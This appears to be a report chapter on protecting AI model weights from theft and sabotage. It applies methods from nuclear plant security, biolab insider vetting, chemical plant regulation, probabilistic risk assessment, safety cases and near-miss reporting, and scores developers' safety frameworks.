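Nuclear plants, biological laboratories and chemical plants have had to plan for intruders and disloyal employees for decades. Civilian nuclear plants in the United States have the most developed method. The government describes in writing the attacker that a plant must be able to stop, the plant's owner builds defences against that attacker, and a team of mock attackers tries to get through them.

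### An attacker described in writing

The design basis threat describes the attack a nuclear plant's owner must prepare for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has had one in its regulations since 1979. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers with military training who are ready to kill or die and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and silenced automatic weapons, travel by land or water, and may split up to use several entrances. An employee may give them information, disable the alarms or join the fighting. The owner must also prepare for an insider, vehicle and boat bombs, and a cyberattack. The public text leaves out the number of attackers.

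This is more useful to an architect than RAND's attacker categories, which don't cover what the attackers carry or which door they use. An AI developer could write its own version for each site. One entry might be a bribed technician with a valid badge, 20 minutes alone at a rack and a memory interposer in his bag. The developer could then check each safeguard against him.

A design basis threat also limits what the owner has to defend against. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the commission never required defences against attacks by jets or drones. A separate regulation excuses owners from defending against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because that defence is the state's responsibility. Civilian reactors are therefore a poor precedent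 for SL5, which is meant to resist foreign states, and government nuclear weapons sites are a closer one.

### Protection graded by consequence

Nuclear rules require more protection where a failure would do more harm. The level of protection against theft depends mostly on the type and amount of material. Under international recommendations, two kilograms of plutonium gets the highest level, while a few hundred grams gets a lower one.

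For sabotage, the grade depends on what an attacker could release. In June 2026 the commission proposed lighter rules for some sites that store used reactor fuel in sealed casks, whose owners would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) explains that the casks are robust and that these sites have no working reactor nearby to damage.

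The same proposal would exempt reactor owners from most of the physical protection rules for reactors if they can show that their reactor has no "achievable target sets", even if guards and operators do nothing. An achievable target set is a combination of equipment that the attackers in the design basis threat could disable, and whose loss would release more radiation than the legal limit. The exemption would reward designers for making reactors hard to wreck.

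A data centre operator could do a similar analysis by listing the combinations of transformers, pumps and control units whose loss would close the site for six months. Keeping spare transformers in a separate building would shorten the list and might cost less than extra guards.

The result depends heavily on which harms count. Lyman objects that if saboteurs caused a meltdown like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's new radiation test would not treat it as sabotage, because the public's exposure would stay within the limits. The NRC says existing reactors would meet the new test by continuing to prevent serious damage to the core. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it graded its sites only by the harm that stolen weights could do, since a site with no valuable weights may still be expensive to lose.

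### Calculating whether the guards arrive in time

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has published course material on testing a site's defences on paper. Matter and Rodriguez (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, give this formula:

Effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then kill, capture or drive off the attackers.

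An alarm can lead to interruption only if it leaves the guards enough time to arrive before the attackers finish. The last alarm that does so is the critical detection point. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm, up to and including that point, detects the attackers.

Suppose thieves want to reach a rack that holds a model's weights. The fence alarm has an 80% chance of detecting them, and the door alarm has a 90% chance. The thieves need 11 more minutes after crossing the fence, or 6 after passing the door. The guards need 8 minutes to arrive.

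Only the fence alarm comes early enough, so the probability of interruption is 0.8. If the guards have a 0.9 chance of winning the fight, effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

Suppose the developer fits a stronger rack that takes three more minutes to open. The thieves now need nine minutes after passing the door, so the door alarm becomes useful too. The chance that both alarms miss them is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. The probability of interruption rises to 0.98 and effectiveness to 0.88, so the chance that the thieves succeed falls from 28% to about 12%.

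The table compares this with other changes to the original example.

| Change | Interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| A door alarm that never fails | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Fence detection raised to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Three more minutes of delay at the rack | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Guards arrive in five minutes | 0.98 | 0.88 |

A perfect door alarm would not help here because the guards would still arrive two minutes late. Adding two minutes of delay at the rack would not help either, because the guards would arrive just as the thieves finished. Delay helps only after an alarm has gone off, so a fence that takes longer to climb adds little if nothing detects the climbers until they reach the top.

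Matter and Rodriguez say that a typical facility has hundreds of routes an attacker could take. Because attackers can choose among them, Matter and Rodriguez score the whole site by its weakest route. If the route through the loading dock scores 0.5, so does the site, even if the route through the front door scores higher.

Hackers complicate the calculation because computers run the alarms and locks. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) compares ways of including cyberattacks in the same probabilities. If a hacker silences the fence alarm in the example above, the original design's effectiveness falls from 0.72 to zero. The design with the stronger rack falls only to 0.81, because the door alarm still gives the guards enough time.

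These numbers are better for comparing upgrades than for predicting the result of a real attack. The Sandia course multiplies a path's interruption score by a rough estimate of the guards' chances of winning, but it uses this method only for teaching and calls it "now-discredited". One problem is that the two numbers affect each other, since guards who arrive one at a time with seconds to spare are less likely to win than guards who have had time to gather. In practice, analysts simulate a specific attack from start to finish. The formula also leaves out how likely an attack is, and it works poorly for employees who can walk past the alarms, so the course analyses lone insiders separately.

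### Mock attacks

The American nuclear industry relies on live exercises as well as calculations. In a "force-on-force" inspection, mock attackers try to reach a plant's key equipment and simulate destroying it while the plant's guards try to stop them. Lyman compares it to a sophisticated version of laser tag.

To prepare a force-on-force exercise, NRC inspectors study a nuclear plant's security plan, earlier inspection reports and table-top drills for likely weaknesses, then design a commando-style mock raid around those weaknesses. The plant's owner gets advance notice, partly so that it can keep one set of guards on real duty while another takes part. The nuclear industry hires the mock attackers, but they have to meet the NRC's specifications. Advisers from US Special Operations Command help to judge both sides (NRC, 2013).

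Before September 2001, each nuclear plant had a security exercise about once every eight years. In 2005 Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to conduct one at every plant at least every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

According to Lyman, 57 of the 68 plants then operating had been through an exercise by 1998, and 27 of them failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. He says about 5–10% of plants still fail each year. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports one failure in 23 exercises in 2014. The improvement is probably real, because the commission made the design basis threat tougher after 2001, but outsiders can't check how hard each exercise was because the details are secret.

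In April 2026 the commission decided that, after the current three-year cycle, it would observe exercises run by the plants' owners instead of running its own. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) says the commission will phase out its own drills by 2028, but the official memo, Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), requires only a transition plan by June 2028. In the meantime, owners will have a larger role in designing the mock attacks.

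The commission says its wider overhaul of security inspections keeps the same goals with about half the resources (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, 2026). Lyman replies that owners will have too many opportunities to make sure the defenders win. He also thinks the 2005 law makes the change legally dubious. Lyman has campaigned for stricter rules for more than 20 years, but the 1990s results support him. Owners knew the tests were coming and prepared for them, and almost half still failed. They probably would not have found all those weaknesses by testing themselves.

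The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets a company's own security staff certify its building. A developer could hire an outside team to attempt a break-in and agree beforehand that the developer's managers won't choose the team's route. The team would need permission to try methods that embarrass the company, such as walking in behind an employee or posing as a cooling engineer.

### The Y-12 break-in

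On 28 July 2012 three anti-nuclear protesters broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They cut through the perimeter fences and reached the building that stores bomb-grade uranium for American nuclear weapons. They defaced the building with spray paint and blood, according to Security Magazine. Prosecutors charged them with trespassing and property offences (Oak Ridge Today, 2012).

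The Energy Department inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures at several levels, including "troubling displays of ineptitude" in responding to alarms. Y-12 had failed to maintain critical security equipment and had relied too much on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes such as sending a patrol when a camera is broken.

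*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Y-12 spent more than $50 million on upgrading its physical security, but that the inspector general found it still had no comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security and access systems. In the Sandia formula, an alarm that nobody checks has a detection probability of zero, whatever detection rate the manufacturer claims.

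A second incident made the break-in look less like bad luck. Inspectors then planned to test the guards' knowledge, but the day before the test, an inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of a guard company official escorting him (DOE Office of Inspector General). The inspectors had to stop and rewrite the test. According to Security Magazine, the inspector general partly blamed the government's "eyes on, hands off" approach to supervising contractors.

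The Y-12 case shows that even a government weapons site, where the danger has been obvious for decades, can neglect its alarms. It doesn't show that the protesters could have stolen uranium, because they damaged the outside of the building but did not get in. AI developers are likely to have the same problem with alarms, especially if their sensors produce hundreds of false alarms for every real one. They should measure how quickly someone checks each alarm and how long broken equipment stays broken. These figures are easy to collect and would probably have revealed Y-12's weaknesses before the break-in.

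### Germ laboratories and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about two decades. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

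No court tested the evidence against Ivins. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his custody, but a National Academy of Sciences committee said in 2011 that the science alone could not establish the spores' origin. If the FBI was right, fences and guards offered almost no protection, because the attacker was authorized to enter the laboratory and handle anthrax.

American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents, must register with the government, keep inventories and restrict access. Under rules that followed a 2002 law, the FBI checks everyone who will have access for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal record. A single check of this kind might have cleared Ivins, who had no such record, but an expert panel concluded in 2011 that his long history of psychiatric problems should have disqualified him from working with anthrax.

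In 2012 the government added stricter rules for the most dangerous agents. Laboratories must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also give colleagues a way to report worrying behaviour. These rules would have had a better chance of catching someone like Ivins, but they rely on colleagues speaking up and on managers being willing to remove a valued scientist from his work.

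Germs resemble model weights more closely than uranium does. A scientist can take a tiny sample and grow more of it elsewhere, and the vial in the freezer will look untouched. An inventory therefore protects germs from theft much less well than it protects uranium, and laboratories have to rely more on judging whether their staff can be trusted. AI developers are in a similar position with staff who can copy weights. However, they can let researchers send questions to a model without giving them access to its file, while a microbiologist usually has to handle the germ.

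### The chemical programme that lapsed

The US government used to run a security programme for chemical plants called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Sites had to report dangerous chemicals to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which identified the high-risk sites. Those sites had to follow a security plan and accept inspections. CISA also checked the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals for links to terrorism.

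Congress had authorised the programme only for a limited time. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline (Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). When the programme expired on 28 July, about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by its rules, according to a notice reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

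After the US chemical security programme, CFATS, lapsed in 2023, CISA could still give advice, but it couldn't inspect sites or require them to follow their security plans. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reports CISA's estimate that about 160 inspections and checks of 9,000 names for terrorist links were being missed each month. Four months after the lapse, Murray wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years. She ran CISA's chemical security work, so she had an interest in the programme's return, but nobody disputes that the checks stopped.

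Responsible owners could keep their guards and cameras after the lapse, and many probably did. But a private company cannot check its staff against the government's terrorism records, so even careful owners lost that protection immediately. An AI developer that relies on the government to vet its weight custodians would face the same risk. It should plan for the service stopping, for example by keeping the list of custodians short enough to go several months without new appointments.

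The nuclear changes of 2026 show that a permanent regulator can also relax its rules. They followed a May 2025 executive order that told the commission to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. Rules on drills and staffing are much easier to relax than walls are to remove, which is a reason to build in as much protection as possible from the start.

### What nuclear security costs

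Few public figures exist for the full cost of guarding one nuclear site. The largest public figure is for the whole Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons sites. An unnamed official told POGO in 2012 that the department spent $1.2 billion a year on security (POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*). This is weak evidence, and it covers sites much more sensitive than a power plant.

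The cost of guards is easier to estimate. US rules have required every nuclear power plant to have at least ten armed responders available. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each guard works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and training, ten posts need about 49 guards. At an assumed $150,000 each for pay, benefits and equipment, they would cost about $7.3 million a year. Guarding the $2 billion data centre in Gladstone AI's sabotage example with the same force would cost a little under 0.4% of its price each year. The estimate leaves out managers, barriers, sensors and exercises, so the full cost would be higher.

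The NRC's June 2026 proposal would remove the minimum of ten responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. Plants could also rely partly on the police or, with the NRC's approval, entirely on them. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily future savings are discounted. That total also covers changes to drug and alcohol testing, so it doesn't measure what guards cost.

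If an AI developer relied on police who needed 20 minutes to arrive, its barriers would have to delay intruders for longer than that. This might be possible with a vault, but it is difficult with a server hall that technicians enter every day.

### How well the comparison holds

The biggest difference between uranium and model weights is that a thief can copy weights without removing them. A nuclear site can weigh its material and find that some is missing. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, covers how this accounting relates to physical protection in its guidance on evaluating a site's defences. Guards also get a second chance to stop a uranium thief on the way out, whereas a thief who sends model weights out over a network never has to pass them.

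However, the timing method still works for a network theft if an egress limit delays the thief. If copying the file takes half a year and an alarm goes off in the first week, the developer can investigate for another week and still cut the connection before most of the file has left. But an alarm that goes off on Friday evening and isn't read until Monday comes too late if the copying takes only a weekend.

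Another difference is that developers use weights all day. A nuclear site can lock its weapons-grade material in a vault and open it rarely, with two people watching. A developer that did this with its weights could not run its product or do its research. A power reactor is a better comparison, because it runs continuously while very few people ever get near the fuel. Developers could similarly let most staff use a finished model only through a tightly restricted connection.

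The danger from a model also changes much faster than the danger from nuclear material. Plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but a new training run may give a model a dangerous ability within months, and the value of a stolen copy can fall just as quickly. Nuclear regulation moves slowly by comparison. Congress told the commission in 2005 what to consider in revising its design basis threat, and the revision arrived in April 2007. An AI model would have become obsolete in that time. Models are also harder to grade than nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but have to estimate what a model could help someone do. Developers would do best to design the building for the most dangerous model they expect to keep there, and to review staff access and egress limits with each new model.

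Private AI companies also lack the government support that nuclear plants receive. Most American nuclear plants belong to companies too, but the law keeps their security plans secret, federal agencies help define the threat, and the FBI checks their workers' criminal histories. Under the June 2026 proposal, plants could rely on an FBI service that automatically reports workers' new offences, and repeat some background checks less often. An AI developer can copy a nuclear plant's fences and drills, but it can't obtain this support by itself.

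Frontier AI still depends on physical things. Weights have to sit on drives and accelerators, in a building that a limited number of people can enter. A developer can count its machines, give each one an identity, notice when one goes missing, and list everyone who has entered the secured zone. The nuclear method applies with few changes to an armed break-in, a stolen server or sabotage of the cooling system.

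This reply is convincing for those attacks but much weaker for others. Counting accelerators doesn't reveal that somebody has copied a file, and a fence doesn't stop an engineer from explaining a training technique to a competitor. Even for physical attacks, the nuclear industry tests its defenses against a fairly small group of violent attackers. The results provide little evidence of how well those defenses would work against a patient intelligence service that recruits a technician and waits three years before asking him for anything.

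## How a developer manages risk, and where the methods come from

Suppose a company is about to train a model that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and the company worries that the weights will be stolen. It has to decide how serious the danger is, what to do about it, and whether to go ahead if the safeguards aren't good enough.

The methods for making such decisions are mostly older than AI. In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reviewed ten techniques from other dangerous industries that AI companies could use to assess risk. Schuett also proposed that AI companies copy the way banks divide responsibility for risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combined many such methods into one process for frontier developers. The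 table applies a similar process to the theft of weights.

| Step | What the developer does | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Works out who might steal the weights, how, and what they could do with them | An entry in the risk register, with written scenarios |
| Estimate | Puts a probability and a size of harm on each scenario | A risk model |
| Compare | Sets the estimate against the most risk it will accept | A written risk tolerance and a finding that the risk is above or below it |
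| Choose safeguards | Picks measures that bring the risk down far enough | A plan with a budget and dates |
| Assign an owner | Makes one executive answerable for this risk | A name in the register |
| Test | Pays outsiders to try to steal a dummy file | A test report listing the faults |
| Decide | Weighs the evidence that the site is safe enough | A safety case and a signed decision to proceed, delay or stop |
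| Report and revise | Records thefts, near misses and new methods of attack | Incident reports and a new version of the register |

Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this before the final training run. Before the run, a developer can write the scenarios, set the risk tolerance and predict which safeguards it will need, although it can't measure the finished model's abilities until afterward. Starting early is nearly essential for preventing theft, because a secure building takes years to finish.

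### Estimating the chance of theft

To identify risks, Campos and colleagues want developers to start with every risk in the research literature and leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or doesn't apply. The literature misses new dangers, so testers should also explore the model without a fixed set of questions. For example, a model may have learned little about dangerous germs in training but become helpful on the subject once it can read a long stack of papers, which could be supplied by a user or by someone who stole the model.

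The developer can estimate the risk with probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power. Nuclear analysts draw an event tree, which starts with a fault such as a broken pipe and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the broken valves or human errors that could cause it. The industry has decades of records of how often components fail, such as how often a given kind of pump fails to start, so analysts can combine these rates into a probability of serious damage to the reactor.

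An event tree for stolen weights might have the following steps. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A capable thief makes an attempt this year | 0.5 |
| The thief reaches the weights | 0.2 |
| The thief gets a full copy out | 0.5 |
| The copy reaches someone who wants to kill many people and has the other means to do it | 0.1 |
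| The attack succeeds because of the model's help | 0.02 |

Multiplying the first three gives a 5% chance of theft each year. Multiplying all five gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass killing. If an egress limit cuts the third figure to 0.05, the final risk falls to 1 in 100,000.

The tree works for AI security too, because people using it have to say which step a safeguard affects. The numbers are harder to estimate, because a nuclear operator can count pump failures but an AI developer has no confirmed theft of frontier weights to count. Breaches of other systems, such as the infiltration of Microsoft's email that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions, are only a rough guide. If the second, fourth and fifth figures in the table are each three times too low, the final risk estimate is 27 times too low.

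Unlike pumps, thieves also adapt. When a developer secures one route, attackers try another, so earlier probability estimates no longer apply. A single cause can also defeat several safeguards at once. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables serving several safety systems. At an AI company, a single corrupt administrator might be able to switch off both the egress limit and the alarm that monitors it. Probabilistic risk assessment is more trustworthy for failures of a data centre's power and cooling, because operators have records of those.

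### What 272 experts can and can't supply

Where records are missing, a developer can ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons, and then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each one.

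For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to this section's example, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Without extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

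These figures are alarming, but a developer can't put 21% into its event tree, because the category covers everything from states' autonomous weapons programmes to lone criminals using ordinary AI tools, and nobody estimated how much of the danger comes from stolen weights. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed no one would also count as a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% figure, about 15% to 27.5%, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how close the experts are to the truth.

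A developer also can't treat the fall from 21% to 12% as the value of good security. The survey's description of "pragmatic" precautions was deliberately vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and the survey included no question about which precautions work.

The probabilities can't be combined either. Someone who treated 18 risks of 10% as independent would calculate an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them because the categories overlap. In it, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% risk as intolerable. He is right about those industries, but their limits apply to estimates built on engineering analysis and accident records. The comparison is therefore a reason to investigate further,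 but it doesn't measure how far AI exceeds a limit.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

A risk estimate is only useful for a decision if the developer has said how much risk is too much. In aviation, regulators set that limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the risk tolerance for AI, through a democratic process. Until they do, each company sets its own tolerance implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is.

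Staff can't check a probability of mass deaths from day to day, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures the danger, such as the model's score on a test of laboratory skills. A key control indicator measures the safeguards, such as how often testers manage to remove a dummy file. Once the model's score passes a set threshold, the safeguards have to meet a threshold of their own. If the safeguards can't be improved enough to meet it, the only ways to stay within the tolerance are to make the model less capable or not to build it.

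Experts like thresholds but distrust the measurements they rely on. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and 166 took part. The project involved researchers from Oxford and the OECD. The table gives average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
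|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There are no reliable methods for estimating the risks | 1.23 |
| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which abilities | 1.13 |
| A risk threshold should not work as a strict rule for decisions | 0.00 |
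| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed more strongly (1.49) that a company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold. This is sensible, since an automatic ban would give a company a strong reason to produce a low risk estimate. But a threshold that only triggers more study can also let a company put off a decision. A developer could set a time limit for the extra study in advance and keep the model in its most secure building until the study ends.

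Respondents from the private sector were much less supportive than other respondents of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). The survey measures opinion and doesn't test whether thresholds reduce harm. Schuett and colleagues also note that they didn't ask whether thresholds are the right tool, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are.

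### The British duty to keep reducing risk

A company that has just met a risk tolerance may stop improving. British law deals with this by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may refuse a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

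British safety regulators use three bands of risk. They treat a worker's risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as generally intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Respondents to the thresholds survey supported the same rule for AI, with an average score of 0.90.

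For theft, the rule is most useful where the answer is obvious. Blocking uploads to personal accounts costs little and removes an easy route, so a developer would find it hard to justify not doing it, even if it can't say exactly how much the block reduces the risk. The rule gives much less guidance on something like a $100 million bunker, where the answer depends on how many attacks the bunker would prevent and how much preventing them is worth. The later discussion of spending covers this question.

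British inspectors usually ask first whether the employer has followed established good practice, and rarely start with a calculation. There is little established good practice so far for securing AI data centres. A developer might also count months of lost sales as part of a safeguard's cost, which could make almost any delay look disproportionate. An outsider should therefore check the costs as well as the benefits.

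### Who owns the risk

Somebody has to be accountable for the theft risk and have the authority to spend money on reducing it. Campos and colleagues call this person the risk owner. At an AI company, this might be the head of security, who may find it hard to ask for a delay if they report to the executive in charge of launching the model.

Banks divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". Traders and their managers take risks and are responsible for controlling them. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges the traders' estimates. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. The collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995 showed the danger of combining such roles. Nick Leeson, its trader in Singapore, also controlled the office that recorded his trades, which let him hide losses of more than £800 million.

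To prevent weight theft, the research and security teams would run the safeguards, a risk department would question their estimates, and auditors would check that the egress limit in the plan exists on the actual network. This arrangement doesn't need failure data, so it carries over to AI better than probabilistic risk assessment does. Its weakness in AI is a shortage of independent experts. A bank can hire risk staff who have seen hundreds of similar loans go bad, but few people understand frontier training clusters well enough to challenge the engineers who run them, and most who do are those same engineers. A risk department also has little to enforce if the company has never set a risk tolerance.

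### Tests and safety cases

Before deciding, the developer should find out whether its safeguards work, for example by paying outsiders to try to remove a dummy file the size of the real weights. A successful attempt reveals a specific fault, while failed attempts are weaker evidence. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, by testers as good as the real thieves. The developer would also have to start counting again after any major change to the site.

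The developer then has to assemble the evidence into an argument. Offshore oil companies in Britain do this with safety cases, which became compulsory after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on that North Sea platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas leaked and exploded, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators be required to show they had found and controlled the major hazards on each platform, rather than just follow detailed rules. Under regulations made in 1992, a platform can't operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

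A safety case for weights would start with a precise claim, such as "a state agency's routine operation is unlikely to obtain this model's weights from this site within a year". It would divide this claim into smaller ones about hackers, intruders and insiders, and support each with evidence such as test reports and records of who entered the secured zone. The developer could instead argue that the model can't give a thief dangerous help, in which case weaker security may be enough.

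Safety cases suit AI because they put the burden of proof on the developer and expose assumptions to criticism. Experts in the thresholds survey supported preparing one when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.97). But a developer may change its model or chips within months, whereas an oil platform stays much the same for years. A safety case that relied on attestation in autumn 2025 would have needed revision as soon as researchers published the interposer attacks. A developer should therefore list the events that would invalidate its safety case and state who checks for them.

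### Learning from near misses

The United States set up its system for reporting aviation near misses after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

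The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about recurring dangers. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so reporting them could provide some of the data that AI developers lack. A developer might report a stranger in a server room, a failed egress alarm or a contractor who turned down a bribe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines incident reporting to include security breaches, near misses and information about threats, but finds that mandatory reporting is concentrated in the European Union. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets tests for an official reporting system,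 including a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, and formal arrangements for sharing what people report.

Incident reporting is harder in security than in aviation. A published report of a security weakness helps the next attacker, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, removing the company's name may not hide its identity. The body that collects the reports would therefore have to share details privately and publish only general lessons. It would also receive no reports of undetected thefts.

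A developer also needs to act on the reports it collects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research which found that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to a visible response or correction. A developer can improve on this by giving every report an owner and a deadline, and by reviewing the original risk estimate when a report contradicts it.

### How developers' written frameworks score

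*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the research group SaferAI, provides the best evidence on how much of this process developers have promised to follow. It covers 12 companies' frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on the process Campos and colleagues describe.

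Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the process | Median score | Score with every best existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as owners and audits | 20% | 75% |

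The large gap in governance suggests that most companies could improve by copying their peers. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. But in risk analysis, even a framework that combined the best commitments would score only 39%. Most companies explained how they would decide whether to develop or release a model, but none defined its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

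Companies scored especially poorly on measurable security targets. Several described in words how secure their weights should be, but only two scored above zero for a quantitative target. Google DeepMind earned 50%, largely by referring to RAND's security levels. Even that score is generous, because RAND's levels rest on expert judgement and nobody has measured how often an SL3 or SL4 site would stop a thief. A better target might be that testers with a stated budget and an ordinary employee's badge fail to steal the weights in a stated number of attempts. Companies also provided little evidence that their security measures were sufficient. Amazon earned the top score for this, 50%, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its safeguards.

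The scores rate documents rather than practice, so a company with good guards would score badly if its framework was vague, and could score well while breaking detailed promises. A low score is therefore good evidence that a company has made few commitments outsiders can hold it to, but weaker evidence that its weights are easy to steal. SaferAI staff also wrote the process they used as a benchmark, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, with its framework. They published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment period closed.

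### Safety or paperwork

A company could complete every step of this process and still be easy to rob. The industries that developed the methods have had this problem.

The clearest example is a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had finished the safety case shortly before. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers and left many hazards unresolved. The people involved had widely assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as a formality. An AI company that has never noticed a theft could easily assume that its security is good and treat its own safety case the same way.

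Having a risk department and written limits doesn't ensure that a company controls its risks. JPMorgan had both in early 2012, when traders at its London office built up positions that eventually lost more than $6 billion. US Senate investigators found that the traders' unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The unit had also switched to a new model that roughly halved its estimated risk. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security.

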